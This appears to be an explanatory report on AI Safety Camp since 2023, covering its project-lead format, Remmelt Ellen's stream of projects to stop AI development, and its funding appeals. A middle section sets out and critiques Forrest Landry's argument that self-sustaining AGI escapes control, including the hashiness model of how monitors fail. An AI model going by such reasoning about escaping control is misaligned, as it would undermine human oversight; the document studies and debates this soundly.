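# AI Safety Camp since 2023: Remmelt Ellen, the projects to stop AI development, and the search for funding

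## How AI Safety Camp works and how it came to host projects to stop AI

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme for people who want to start working on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Participants join small teams, and each team spends about three months on a project that its leader proposed the previous autumn. The projects include philosophy, law, public campaigning and experiments on language models. The camp began in 2018 and has run roughly once a year since. Its eleventh edition took place in early 2026.

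Most projects have dealt with alignment, which means trying to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or with understanding how existing models behave. Since edition 9, in early 2024, the camp has also had a separate area for projects that aim to slow, restrict or end AI development. Remmelt Ellen, the organiser who selects them, believes nobody can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can) safe in the long run. Linda Linsefors, who ran edition 9 with him, did not share that belief.

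### One cycle, from August to April

*AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (Linsefors, 2024) gives the calendar for editions 9 and 10. The organisers plan in August, take applications from would-be project leads in September and help them improve their proposals in October. Would-be team members apply in November, and the leads choose among the applicants in December. The camp runs from mid-January to mid-April. Edition 11 kept nearly the same dates.

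A project lead (a "research lead" in earlier editions) proposes a project, picks the team and works on the project throughout. For research projects, the organisers ask for some earlier research experience; a year of a PhD, a research internship or a previous safety programme is enough. For projects to stop harmful AI development, edition 11 instead required applicants to have overseen work of that kind or to send a solid plan for recruiting teammates who had. For example, someone who wanted to help tech workers build bargaining power needed experience of doing that.

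In its proposal template, AI Safety Camp invites applicants to submit unfinished plans. Everyone who applies on time gets written comments and at least one call with an organiser. The organisers then judge only the revised plan. In edition 9, they considered how the work would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do it in three months, what harm it might cause, and whether the project lead had the skill and time. They rejected anything they expected to advance AI capabilities more than safety.

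The camp posts accepted plans on its website, where anyone can read them and apply to particular teams. The leads interview applicants and choose their team members. For edition 11, they had until 21 December to do this, four weeks after applications closed. The camp asked every team member to work ten hours a week and attend weekly meetings, according to its *11th edition* page; two years earlier the minimum had been five hours. After an opening weekend on 10 and 11 January, the teams worked on their own schedules until 19 April, with final presentations planned for the following week, probably at an online conference. Some teams continue afterwards, though the organisers advise against committing to that at the start.

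The organisers do not expect much from three months of part-time work by people who have only just met. In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors (2025) ranked learning by doing as the camp's main benefit, finding collaborators second, and the direct results of projects below both. Each plan must still aim at a real effect on the world, as much because people learn from the attempt as because it might succeed.

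### Why the camp turned to project leads

Many research training programmes depend on established mentors, including MATS, a selective full-time AI safety programme that people often compare with AI Safety Camp. The camp relied on mentors only once, in edition 6. In editions 1 to 5, the organisers admitted participants first, and everyone then brainstormed ideas and formed teams around the ones they liked. Linsefors remembers this as "kind of a mess" because it was hard to coordinate and the members of some teams only superficially wanted the same thing. Since edition 8, each project has had a plan before its team forms, so applicants know what they are joining.

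The change also saved a great deal of work. The organisers wrote in their December 2023 appeal, *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, that handling team applications had been the most time-consuming part of running the camp. Reviewers often could not tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills, but a project lead usually can. The camp also does not have to compete with other programmes for the few well-known researchers willing to mentor, because it looks for leads who might become well known later.

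Edition 3 took place in a Spanish hotel, but edition 4 moved online when COVID struck, which removed the cost of venues and flights. Adding project leads later allowed the camp to grow quickly. Edition 9 had 159 participants and a staff of two, compared with 251 participants in the first eight editions combined.

Linsefors does think the camp lost something when participants stopped helping to invent the projects. Online, they also rarely meet anyone outside their own team, because most are too busy with the project and the rest of their lives. A few project leads have let their teams decide what to work on, against her advice. She would like more leads to try this, but would expect more of those who did.

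An obvious worry about the camp is that inexperienced leads direct inexperienced teams. Leads may offer mentorship, but it is not their job, and some have team members more senior than they are. Linsefors answers that writing a plan and leading one project is much easier than mentoring people in general, and that the camp makes up for some of the inexperience by helping with the plan and requiring the lead to work alongside the team. The October revisions therefore matter a lot, because the organisers have little involvement once a project starts, and the team mostly has to deal with any weaknesses left in the plan.

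### The organisers

Linsefors started the camp. She has a PhD in physics, interned at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, and helped run editions 1, 8, 9 and 10. She stepped back after edition 10 and returned to research. She explained that she tires of running the same event repeatedly, and denied that anything was wrong with the camp.

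Ellen, a co-founder of the camp, has helped organise every edition except the second. He previously co-founded EA Netherlands, the Dutch effective altruism organisation. Outside the camp he works with researchers who argue that there are fundamental limits to how well AGI can be controlled, and with groups that want to restrict AI companies, including artists, environmentalists and the campaigners of PauseAI and Stop AI.

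Robert Kralisch joined for edition 10 and took charge of what the camp calls conceptual and technical AI safety research. He is an independent alignment researcher, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, supported his earlier work. Ellen wrote in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, an appeal posted in December 2024, that this work covered the theory of language models as simulators, the theory of agents, and designs for AI systems with reasoning that is easier to follow. Kralisch also mentors junior researchers informally. Linsefors vouched for him as her replacement, although she thought a camp of this size needed three organisers and her departure left two.

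### Edition 9 divides in two

The call for edition 9, in September 2023, offered prospective project leads two areas. "To not build uncontrollable AI" was for work to restrict corporations' scaling of AI, and "Everything else" included attempts to control or align AGI.

Linsefors explained the division in January 2024, after a critic had publicly questioned Ellen's judgement. She and Ellen held different beliefs about AI risk, so they had split the camp into streams, and each could accept projects into their own stream without the other's agreement. Ellen thought aligning AGI was impossible and was therefore interested only in projects that aimed to stop AI progress. Linsefors thought alignment was probably possible, but believed the field needed more time whether or not Ellen was right. She therefore thought a project that slowed AI development was worth having, provided its side effects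 were not too bad.

A year later, Linsefors wrote that Ellen had so far accepted no project that Linsefors herself would have rejected. If that is right, all of Ellen's projects would also have been accepted if the two had decided on every proposal together. Linsefors had also suggested listing the Stop/Pause AI projects first on the website, to give them more attention.

Newcomers did not have to accept Ellen's conclusion about AGI to join his area, which soon went by the name "Do Not Build Uncontrollable AI". He welcomed anyone who held at least one of these views:

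- the world is not on track to solve the safe control of AGI;
- there are fundamental limits to controlling AGI, so it cannot stay safe over the long term;
- corporations are causing increasing harm through the way they scale up the use of AI models.

Ellen held all three. Linsefors's view that the field needed more time is close to the first. The last does not mention AGI, so people concerned mainly with the treatment of artists or the spread of unreliable products could also hold it.

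Three of the four projects in the area's first year fitted that broader description. One set out to specify the domain that a model should be designed for and used in. Another produced journalism about current misuses of generative AI, and a third helped creative professionals bring claims under existing law. Ellen considered the fourth, an assessment of possible messaging campaigns aimed at the US Congress, a borderline case. After several calls with its lead, he let it go ahead on condition that the lead recruit people with expertise in policy communication, which the lead did. One former participant still worried that most of the area was advocacy, and that newcomers might not realise how unusual its views were within AI safety.

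### How hard it is to get a project accepted

Neither stream was very selective. In edition 9 the organisers rejected a third of the proposals for "Do Not Build Uncontrollable AI" and a fifth of the rest, according to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*. The difference means little because the numbers are small. The first stream accepted four projects, so it received about six proposals and rejected two. The other accepted 25, so it must have received around 31 and rejected about six.

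The rates are low because the organisers deliberately accept every project that meets a minimum standard, rather than making projects compete for a fixed number of places. In her own stream, Linsefors required each lead to have thought about AI risk and to be able to explain why the plan might help, and she discussed this with all of them. Beyond that, she favoured trying everything, partly because she thinks there is a good chance that nobody has yet thought of the solution to alignment. In her view, participants are adults who can read a plan and decide for themselves whether it is worth their time.

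Chris Leong, who led a project in edition 10 and donated to the camp, thought this asked too much of beginners. In a comment under Ellen's appeal, he wanted the organisers to filter more and to insist on a strong theory of impact. Linsefors replied that a sensible theory of impact was already among the main criteria. They probably disagree about how strong the theory needs to be, and Leong has a point that people new to a field are the least able to tell a promising plan from a merely coherent one. Kralisch seems to have been stricter. For edition 11, he accepted 19 of the 31 proposals he assessed, according to AI Safety Camp's fundraising page.

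### Editions 9 to 11 in numbers

| | Edition 9 (2024) | Edition 10 (2025) | Edition 11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team applications | 222 | 420 | – |
| Projects | 29 advertised, 26 run | 32 advertised | 27 advertised |
| Participants | 159 | 192 accepted, plus leads | – |
| Stop/Pause AI projects | 4 | 5 advertised | 5 advertised |

For edition 9, the organisers opened applications for 29 projects in late 2023 and reported 26 under way in January 2024. They also reported 130 participants that January, while Linsefors counted 159 in April, and elsewhere the organisers rounded the number to 150. The 130 most likely left out the research leads. A cost estimate from early 2024 uses 130 for participants who were not research leads, and adding one lead for each of the 26 projects gives 156, close to Linsefors's count.

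For edition 10, Ellen reported 405 applications in December 2024, and Linsefors reported 420 a month later. She said 192 applicants, or 46 percent, were accepted, and that she was proud of this relatively high rate. Ellen said his figure was a 65 percent increase, which implies about 245 applications the year before, rather than the 222 reported in the December 2023 appeal. With either baseline, applications grew much faster than the number of projects.

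The Stop/Pause AI area has stayed small. In December 2023 the organisers hoped that funding would let it grow from four projects to fifteen in the next edition. Edition 10 had five advertised projects in the area, two of which still needed leaders. Ellen later estimated that there were about five in each of 2024 and 2025, and roughly five times as many projects in other areas.

Edition 11's projects in this area are harder to count. The organisers' list from November 2025 opens with five that clearly belong, but according to AI Safety Camp's fundraising page, the number doubled to ten. The higher figure may include the next five on the list, which appear on the camp's website under a heading about wiser decisions on AI infrastructure and use. They cover the psychological risks of chatbots, safety scorecards for AI companies, public mobilisation, permits for large training runs and a governance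 protocol for AI agents. Five is the safer count because most of these would steer AI development more than stop it, and the summary of the scorecard project includes doubts about whether protesting for bans is the only way forward.

The projects have changed more in kind than in number. By edition 10, three of the five projects directly served campaign groups. Two were for PauseAI, which wants a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI systems. One of these was to write PauseAI's growth strategy, and the other was to improve its lobbying and its conversations with the public. The third planned video advertisements for the Stop AI campaign. The other two projects were a course on gaps in AI law and a policy paper on how to halt training runs larger than GPT-4's.

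In edition 11, the five projects were a YouTube channel about losing control of AI, a writers' circle led by Ellen, outreach to hundreds of people and groups already campaigning against AI's harms, a model of possible routes to an international treaty, and a search for local organisers by Stop AI. Stop AI demands a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence and uses nonviolent resistance. AI Safety Camp's page for the edition omits the Stop AI project and lists only the other four in that area, but it still gives a total of 27 projects, which includes the Stop AI one.

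## Remmelt Ellen's case against AI development, and the replies

In 2015, Ellen began organising for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. By 2023 he was raising money for lawsuits against AI companies through Manifund, a website where projects publicly ask for donations. In a comment there, he wrote that he had never imagined becoming so critical of the community he was building. He had held more than a hundred conversations about his concerns and watched people carry on as before. He now says on his Manifund profile that he no longer considers himself part of effective altruism.

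Ellen defends an argument by Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and former Pentagon engineer. Landry's ambiguous prose and apparent confidence put Ellen off at first. About five months after reading a draft, Ellen questioned him for three hours on a call. Some answers made sense to Ellen, while others sounded like "a word salad". He accepted the argument after months of checking the reasoning. He wrote seven summaries of it, but each needed a lot of one-to-one explanation before even a few patient readers could follow it.

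### The uncontrollability argument

Ellen still recommends his June 2023 summary, *The Control Problem* (Ellen, 2023), to newcomers. It defines AGI as "self-sufficient learning machinery", meaning artificial parts that together learn, act in many domains, and need no people to run, repair or manufacture them. A corporation that automated its entire supply chain would qualify. GPT-4 did not, although he no longer considered it a narrow AI either. The definition is more demanding than the usual one, so the argument does not cover an AI that could do every office job but still relied on people to mine copper and build chip factories.

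The argument then runs in five steps:

1. A self-sustaining AGI consists of a great many parts, both hardware and code, which keep changing. The code learns from new inputs, and the hardware varies slightly from one production run to the next.
2. These parts affect the world around them, and selection acts on the effects. If a part's effects happen to help it survive or multiply, there will be more parts like it later.
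3. Such effects accumulate without anyone planning them. Landry and Ellen call this "substrate-needs convergence", the substrate being the physical material of the machinery. Over time the machinery changes its surroundings towards what artificial parts need.
4. A controller can detect and correct only some of these effects. It has to sense what is happening, model it, simulate the consequences, compare them with a standard of safety, and act in time. Ellen sees fundamental limits at every stage.
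5. Conditions therefore drift away from what people need. Making and running hardware can involve extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, and machines can do without oxygen, while human bodies survive only within a narrow range.

Many AI safety researchers worry about "instrumental convergence", the tendency of a system with almost any goal to seek resources and protect itself because both help it achieve that goal. Substrate-needs convergence does not require goals. Ellen compares it to the evolution of feathers: small dinosaurs had no plan to fly, but structures that turned out to be useful for gliding spread anyway.

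Ellen draws two conclusions. The weaker is that nobody could guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below some acceptable limit, which he thinks would be reason enough on its own never to build AGI. The stronger is that extinction becomes practically certain if the machinery persists for long enough.

People easily move from saying that nobody can prove an AGI will stay safe to saying that it will almost certainly cause extinction. The campaign group Stop AI did this in an October 2024 press release that put the probability of extinction above 99 percent. Ellen, then an organiser with the group, called this "a reasoning leap" in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) and tried to supply the missing steps. He argued that complex systems fail now and then, and that over a long enough period repeated uncontrolled failures push the risk past 99 percent.

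Whether they do depends on how the risk changes over time. Suppose self-sustaining machinery has a constant 1 percent chance each year of wiping people out. The cumulative risk passes 99 percent after 459 years. Now suppose the chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year, because the system gets better at catching its own errors. The cumulative risk then never reaches 2 percent. A long period is not enough by itself, so Ellen also needs to show that error correction cannot keep ahead of selection, which is the fourth step and the hardest to establish.

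*Designing for perpetual control*, a later essay defending the same position, compares safe AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Perpetual motion is impossible because energy is conserved, but no comparable law requires a controller to eventually lose control, so the comparison illustrates the conclusion without supporting it. In a footnote, the essay credits Robert Kralisch, Ellen's fellow organiser, with the good question of whether the code that matters most for control could stay stable while everything around it changes, but does not answer it.

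### Does a controller have to track everything?

Ellen expects control to fail because a more capable system needs more components, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. Ten components have 45 possible pairs, and 100 have 4,950, so ten times as many components make 110 times as many pairs. The number of possible groups of three grows faster still, from 120 to 161,700.

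But a controller does not usually have to track every pair. A thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature, without tracking the air molecules. Engineers also design systems so that most parts cannot affect each other directly. If human survival depends on a manageable list of conditions, such as temperature, oxygen and the level of various poisons, a controller could monitor those and ignore most of what happens inside the machinery. Ellen accepts part of this in *The Control Problem*, where he says that all control is incomplete and asks whether the control available exceeds the control needed, a question that cannot be settled by counting pairs.

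He argues more convincingly that the list may be incomplete. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, damaged the ozone layer for decades before anyone thought to look. People then found the damage and restricted the chemicals, but they had a strong interest in doing so and still ran the factories, whereas the AGI Ellen describes would run its own.

### The hashiness project

The "hashiness" model was an attempt to express this dispute mathematically. Landry developed it over five conversations with Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher who spent many years at Oxford. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing one bit can change the whole output. Sandberg proposed representing both the AGI and the system meant to align it as functions on strings of ones and zeros. Each function has a complexity and a hashiness, which is how much it mixes information.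 The question is when some rule would let the control system keep the AGI's output within a desired set.

For example, a function with 20 input bits has 1,048,576 possible inputs. If the output is dangerous only when the first bit is 1, a controller can check that bit and ignore the rest. If the function is very hashy, dangerous inputs are scattered among safe ones with no pattern. The controller would then have to compute the function itself or store the answer for every input, and a controller much simpler than the AGI could do neither.

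Ellen led a project on this in edition 10, with Sandberg as research lead, Landry as supervisor and grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The project plan, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), acknowledged that there was no mathematical theorem and that Landry had written his reasoning in computer programs and his own analytical language, which other researchers could not readily check. The team hoped to draft at least one paper by April 2025, setting out the premises, the formal model and any resulting proof. A later project would address the stronger claim that conditions converge on human extinction.

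The team's summary after the edition was much more modest. The team described the work as a "first, exploratory step" towards learning which parameters matter for controlling an agent, and how fast the resources needed for control grow with them. It gave no theorem and did not say whether the growth was linear, exponential or subject to sudden jumps. That is a reasonable result for three months of part-time work, but Ellen's argument depends on the answer, because a controller might well keep up if the resources needed grew only linearly.

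Even a theorem would not settle whether a real AGI resembles a hashy function, and AGI builders would have good reason to prefer designs with predictable parts. One critic, in the discussion under *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, expected the project to produce something like Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given interesting property. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program has the property, and people who want a safe AGI need only one safe design.

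### Counterarguments

Lucius Bushnaq, an alignment researcher who took part in edition 6 and later donated to the camp, debated the argument with Ellen and Landry in a shared document. According to Ellen, Bushnaq thought a superintelligence would be powerful enough to control any of its effects that evolution could act on. Ellen replied that extra intelligence requires extra components, so the effects to control always outgrow the capacity to control them. This reply assumes that control has to cover the interactions more or less one by one. Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, also failed to persuade Ellen, who said Pope's counterarguments depended on picturing AGI as a set of agents one could keep track of, an assumption he found shaky.

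Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training language models on human feedback, objected to one of Landry's essays, which appealed to the difficulty of predicting an AI's long-term effects. Christiano pointed out that the long-term effects of having a child are also hard to predict, yet there are acceptable ways to have one. Ellen replied that a child has the same physical needs as other people and AGI hardware does not. This is a fair distinction, but by relying on it Ellen effectively concedes that unpredictability is not enough to condemn AGI. The argument then has to rest on the claim that machinery will reshape the environment to suit itself.

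The critic who mentioned Rice's theorem also asked why failures should build up at all. Semiconductor factories fail all the time, and people and automated systems notice the errors and fix them. I think Ellen's answer was his best in the exchange.

Factories depend on workers, suppliers and customers, so a factory that harmed too many people would lose the economy that supports it. A fully self-sufficient AGI would not have that constraint, leaving deliberate control as the only one. The critic also suggested designing AI systems' motivations carefully and building institutions that reward cooperation. These measures might make selection favour safe behaviour, in which case 99 percent confidence would be too high. Ellen replied that selection also acts on physical components, below the level of agents and their motives.

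In a comment on *The Control Problem*, a reader accepted that the physical needs of machines might matter more in the long run than their initial goals, but thought Ellen had shown only that his scenario was plausible, while he claimed it was logically necessary. The reader suggested that machines could leave Earth or live alongside biological life, and argued that a more intelligent species can restrain itself for many generations, since most Hindus in India have long declined to eat cattle. Ellen replied that the cattle analogy missed the argument, and that a population of machines does not decide anything as a whole, so if some left Earth, others would stay. He added that if the problem were unsolvable in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict AI companies, which is a sensible fallback but a much weaker claim than impossibility. In another copy of the discussion, a reader objected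 that an aligned AI would steer towards good outcomes and not leave them to selection. Ellen replied that it would still have to steer through feedback loops, with all their limits.

### Verdicts on the writing

Much of the criticism was about whether the argument deserved attention. Christiano, who said he had read Landry's essay only lightly, found no mathematics in it, considered it a warning sign that Landry called an informal argument a "proof", and thought scientists would probably regard the writing as "crankery". Bushnaq said he liked and respected Ellen, but that "crank" was roughly the right word on this one technical matter. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where much of the debate took place, called the arguments incomprehensible and said people had already spent many hours giving Ellen feedback. He gave this as his main reason for not funding the camp, although he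 found the idea of stopping AI reasonable.

As Ellen pointed out, none of these remarks identifies a false premise. He complained that critics judged the work on first impressions, and noted that Gödel's incompleteness theorems had also looked strange to other mathematicians. Gödel, though, had published a proof that others could check. Ellen also asked what followed if there was even a 5 percent chance that the reasoning was sound. That is a decent case for paying a few people to check it, but it does not oblige busy researchers to work through Landry's 517-page book on metaphysics.

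Ellen did make some concessions. He and Landry now write "formal reasoning" instead of "proof". He also admitted that he should not have shared some of the posts on the subject, because they were unpolished and explained the reasoning badly.

### Safety-washing and the case against the companies

Ellen's practical case does not depend on Landry. He argues that companies are scaling up AI recklessly and that safety researchers help them by making dangerous products look safe, which he calls "safety-washing". On AI Safety Camp's fundraising page, he worried that alumni might promote simple solutions or sell them to companies. He told potential donors that alumni taking jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind "would be a reason not to donate to us".

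In a 2025 essay, he applied the same reasoning to Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded with a promise to put safety first. Drawing heavily on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, he argued that Dario Amodei and several colleagues had sped up AI development, first by scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor. He guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Hao's reporting that Google did not fully commit to such models until ChatGPT alarmed its leaders supports him, but the size of the effect is a guess. He said the essay was one-sided.

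Ellen argued that training on human feedback deserved little credit for safety, since customers and regulators would have pushed any company to make similar improvements. But if that is true, the researchers who invented the method also deserve less blame for its commercial benefits, which weakens his case. One reader replied that it was better for companies that worry about AI risk to lead the field. Another compared more than $600 billion a year of investment in AI with less than $0.2 billion for safety, and concluded that doubling the safety work would be far easier than noticeably reducing the rest, so campaigners should not alienate the people who work on safety.

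### Lawsuits, allies and Stop AI

Ellen wants AI safety people to join forces with groups that already have complaints about AI companies. Privacy advocates and artists object to the use of personal data and creative work, and workers object to cheap automation. Consumer organisations oppose unsafe products, and environmentalists oppose polluting data centres. The groups do not have to agree about the risk of extinction. Lawsuits fit this alliance because they concern specific harms under existing law. His 2023 proposal sought injunctions over data piracy, the misuse of models and pollution from computing. One potential donor was unconvinced and would rather have paid him to lead a protest march.

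He also hoped to exploit the industry's finances. In *OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions* (2024), he noted that OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion that year and predicted that it would fail if concerned communities seriously worked together against it. OpenAI has kept growing since. The scores in Ellen's list of forum posts show that LessWrong readers liked this side of his work better than his activism. A warning about an AI market crash had 43 points and a map of copyright suits had 39, while his post on barricading OpenAI had -16.

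PauseAI campaigns within the law. Ellen organised for Stop AI, which broke away because PauseAI would not allow illegal protests, according to PauseAI's American branch. In October 2024 he announced a peaceful sit-in at OpenAI's gate in San Francisco. His co-organisers, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, were prepared to be arrested repeatedly and then plead necessity, the defence that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. Ellen wrote that the group would refuse to work with any activist who was not peaceful.

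He disagreed with his colleagues on several points. He thought it made no sense to expect AGI within a year, and criticised the press release for combining two incompatible expert surveys into one range. A supporter commenting on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* asked the group to drop the 99 percent figure, since even natural allies in PauseAI would have to distance themselves from it. When another reader called the press release badly written and likely to hurt the cause, Ellen broadly agreed.

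In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after an alleged threat from a man formerly associated with Stop AI, WIRED reported in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*. Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's funds, and that he had renounced nonviolence. It expelled him and alerted the police and the major AI companies. By April 2026, neither co-founder was still in the group, and its new leaders had restated their commitment to nonviolence, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

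Linsefors argues that AI should be slowed because alignment researchers need more time, a case that does not depend on Ellen's uncontrollability argument. Ellen has made the same case to people who reject that argument, saying that even if the problem has a solution, it is worth slowing AI to give researchers time to look for it. Linsefors would use the time to pursue many approaches to alignment, but Ellen suspects that much of this work helps the companies, and wants researchers to find out first whether a solution can exist.

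## Three public appeals for money, 2023 to 2026

AI Safety Camp's money troubles began when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. By July of that year, the camp had received $290,000 from the Future Fund (FTX's charitable arm), $180,000 from Effective Altruism Funds (which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, or LTFF) and $130,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for most of the grants that SFF recommends.

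Nearly half of that $600,000 came from FTX. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* records that the grant was meant to cover part of the two directors' salaries and the costs of an in-person camp. When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can sometimes claw back money it gave away beforehand. The organisers froze $255,000 in case this happened.

In June 2023 they had to freeze a year's salary for three staff, and the operations coordinator left. They still had $99,000 from SFF for edition 9, but SFF had earmarked it for participants' stipends. AI Safety Camp explained in its December 2023 appeal that Ellen and Linsefors therefore ran the edition as volunteers.

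Other grantmakers did not fill the gap. The person who had evaluated the camp for both SFF and LTFF in the previous round told the organisers he was too busy. He guessed he would not be very interested in most of the new projects, or in the "Do Not Build Uncontrollable AI" area. His guess therefore seems to have counted against the camp at both of its remaining large funders.

The organisers had also asked Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, to replace the frozen FTX money, but it declined. Ellen thought Open Philanthropy's regular programmes were a poor fit because they favoured university courses and people already identified as highly promising. He had also criticised it online for supporting AGI companies, and could imagine it had disliked this.

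### Edition 10

The organisers gave donors two budgets for edition 10. The smaller budget, $58,000, would pay two organisers $7,000 a month each for four months and cover $2,000 of software. It included no stipends, and the organisers would not provide continuous support to teams once their projects started. The larger budget, $313,000, would pay three organisers for six months and provide $185,000 in stipends for about 40 project leads and 125 team members.

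Manifund returns all pledges if a project misses its minimum, which was $28,000 in this case. By January 2024 five donors had pledged $7,000 there, and another had given €5,000 directly. The organisers then published a post called *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, warning that they had no savings left to run another edition unpaid and would have to move on to other work. At the budgeted rate, $28,000 would pay two people for only two months. The organisers thought they could use that time to get the project leads started, then leave the rest to them.

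The organisers had to ask Manifund for two more weeks, but the appeal raised $65,500, and other private donors gave $7,500. The total was $15,000 more than the cheap budget, and *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* said the campaign had raised "just enough" to pay Ellen and Linsefors for one more edition. Ellen later said that even this was stretching it, because they had earned nothing from edition 9 and thought back pay would be reasonable.

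SFF gave the camp $30,000 in 2024 through speculation grants, which SFF's advisers can approve before the main round finishes, but the camp got no main grant. Some of the feedback came from someone who was "a big believer in this project". The rest was a general explanation that SFF had about 100 projects to consider and that funding had become scarcer after Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong.

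### Edition 11

Ellen opened the second appeal in December 2024, with a minimum of $15,000 and a goal of $300,000. What the camp would do depended on how much it raised:

| Amount raised | What donors would get |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | No full edition, but help for 10 projects |
| $40,000 | Edition 11, with 25 projects |
| $70,000 | A third organiser and 35 projects |
| $300,000 | Stipends and 40 projects |

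The lower tiers were cheap partly because the camp expected to have at least $21,000 left over from earlier editions. With $15,000 from donors, Ellen and Kralisch would have had $18,000 each, which the appeal called a "basic income". With $40,000 they would have had $30,500 each. Most of the top tier would have gone to stipends of $1,500 per lead and $1,000 per team member. The camp would pay leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else who said the money would help.

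AI Safety Camp conceded in the appeal that many other programmes now trained newcomers, and that the field had a greater shortage of salaries and management than of new people. It argued that the camp was still worth continuing because governments and other institutions might soon want many more people who understood AI risk, and rebuilding the camp would cost more than keeping it going. This is a reasonable argument for a small grant, though less urgent than the claim a year earlier that the field was about to lose one of the main ways for people to join it.

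The deadline was 1 February 2025. When the organisers posted a follow-up on LessWrong in January, they had raised only $6,000. They again warned that they would probably take other jobs if the appeal failed, and that it would then be hard to bring the team back together.

The appeal succeeded. Ellen's Manifund page later showed $45,115 in donations, though some of this may have arrived after the deadline because the page stayed open. The sum was enough for the 25-project edition but not for a third organiser. The camp eventually advertised 27 projects.

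### SFF's 2025 grant and the appeal for edition 12

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) then gave the camp far more than either appeal had raised. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $200,000 for the camp. Of this, $90,000 had no matching condition and included a $20,000 speculation grant. Tallinn pledged the other $110,000 as matching funds, a dollar for every dollar that others gave by 31 March 2026.

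SFF asks each of its recommenders to estimate how useful each further dollar would be to an applicant. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the results. In 2025 SFF had twelve recommenders in three groups, called the Main Track, Fairness Track and Freedom Track. Only the Freedom Track recommended money for the camp, $200,000 in all. Its three members were Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, Nell Watson, and a third person who chose to remain anonymous. SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so a grant doesn't need broad agreement. It also gives applicants a boost if they accept some of their money as a matching pledge.

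The camp first tried to claim the match through a donation page on Every.org. Donors gave $20,000, including $15,000 from two people who wanted it to go to Stop/Pause AI projects. AI Safety Camp told donors that SFF would otherwise keep the matching money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. A donor could therefore bring the camp extra money, but partly at the expense of whatever SFF would have funded later.

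This left $90,000 of the match. Ellen set the same amount as the goal of a new Manifund appeal, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, with a minimum of $20,000 and a deadline of 6 March 2026. If donors gave all $90,000, the match would double it to $180,000. The first $126,000 would cover salaries and other basic costs, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. The rest would let the organisers plan further ahead, and if they reached the full amount, they would look for another organiser. In late January the page still showed no money raised.

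The final total is unclear, but the appeal probably passed its minimum. In a later post on the EA Forum, AI Safety Camp said that up to $50,000 of the match remained. That implies $60,000 in eligible donations, $40,000 of it since the Every.org drive, though some of this may not have gone through Manifund. If the figure is right, the camp had raised $120,000 in donations and matching funds since SFF's announcement, on top of the unconditional $90,000, and was better funded than at any time since it froze the FTX money.

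One donor, Erik Leklem, was on an edition 11 team designing mass movements for responsible AI and was leaving a US government career to work on AI safety. In a comment on AI Safety Camp's appeal, he wrote that he meant his contribution to support action on slowing AI development. He and the two donors on Every.org gave partly because of Ellen's side of the camp.

Edition 12 appears to be going ahead. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) listed team applications as open from 13 to 29 November 2026. The camp normally takes these applications only after accepting projects, so the organisers must be well past the planning stage.

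| | Edition 10 | Edition 11 | Edition 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $28,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Goal or budget | $58,000 or $313,000 | $300,000 | $90,000 |
| Deadline | Early 2024, after a two-week extension | 1 February 2025 | 6 March 2026 |
| Raised on Manifund | $65,500 | $45,115 | Unclear |

### Were the projects getting worse?

Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for LTFF, gave the most detailed account of a refusal. He looked mainly at the project leads and their teams, and was unexcited by almost all of them. He considered funding only the ones he liked, but there were too few. He had no complaint about LTFF's grants to earlier editions, but he thought the leads had become markedly worse and that the camp now depended more on them, so he gave its past record less weight.

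Habryka thought he had been assessing the online edition planned for 2023. If so, he was assessing edition 8, which came before the camp had a separate area for restricting AI, so that area cannot have been a reason for his decision. The evaluator the organisers quoted in December 2023 mentioned the new area, but he was also unenthusiastic about most of the other projects.

Linsefors pointed out that this was one person's opinion. She suspected that the change of format had led Habryka to judge the camp by its projects, which fits his own explanation. Because the camp had a low bar for accepting plans, she expected any reader to find most of the listed projects unimpressive, and different readers to like different ones. This is a good defence of variety, but it doesn't answer Habryka's claim that the leads were worse than before. Neither of them offered a comparison that would settle that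 question.

### Was Ellen the problem?

By January 2025 Habryka's main reason for not supporting the camp had changed. He wrote that Ellen seemed to have "gone off the deep end", and that he would otherwise have considered covering the shortfall himself. His best guess was that closing the camp would be slightly good, since someone else might start something similar. A former participant also refused to support the camp because of Ellen's campaigns against AI art and to stop AI.

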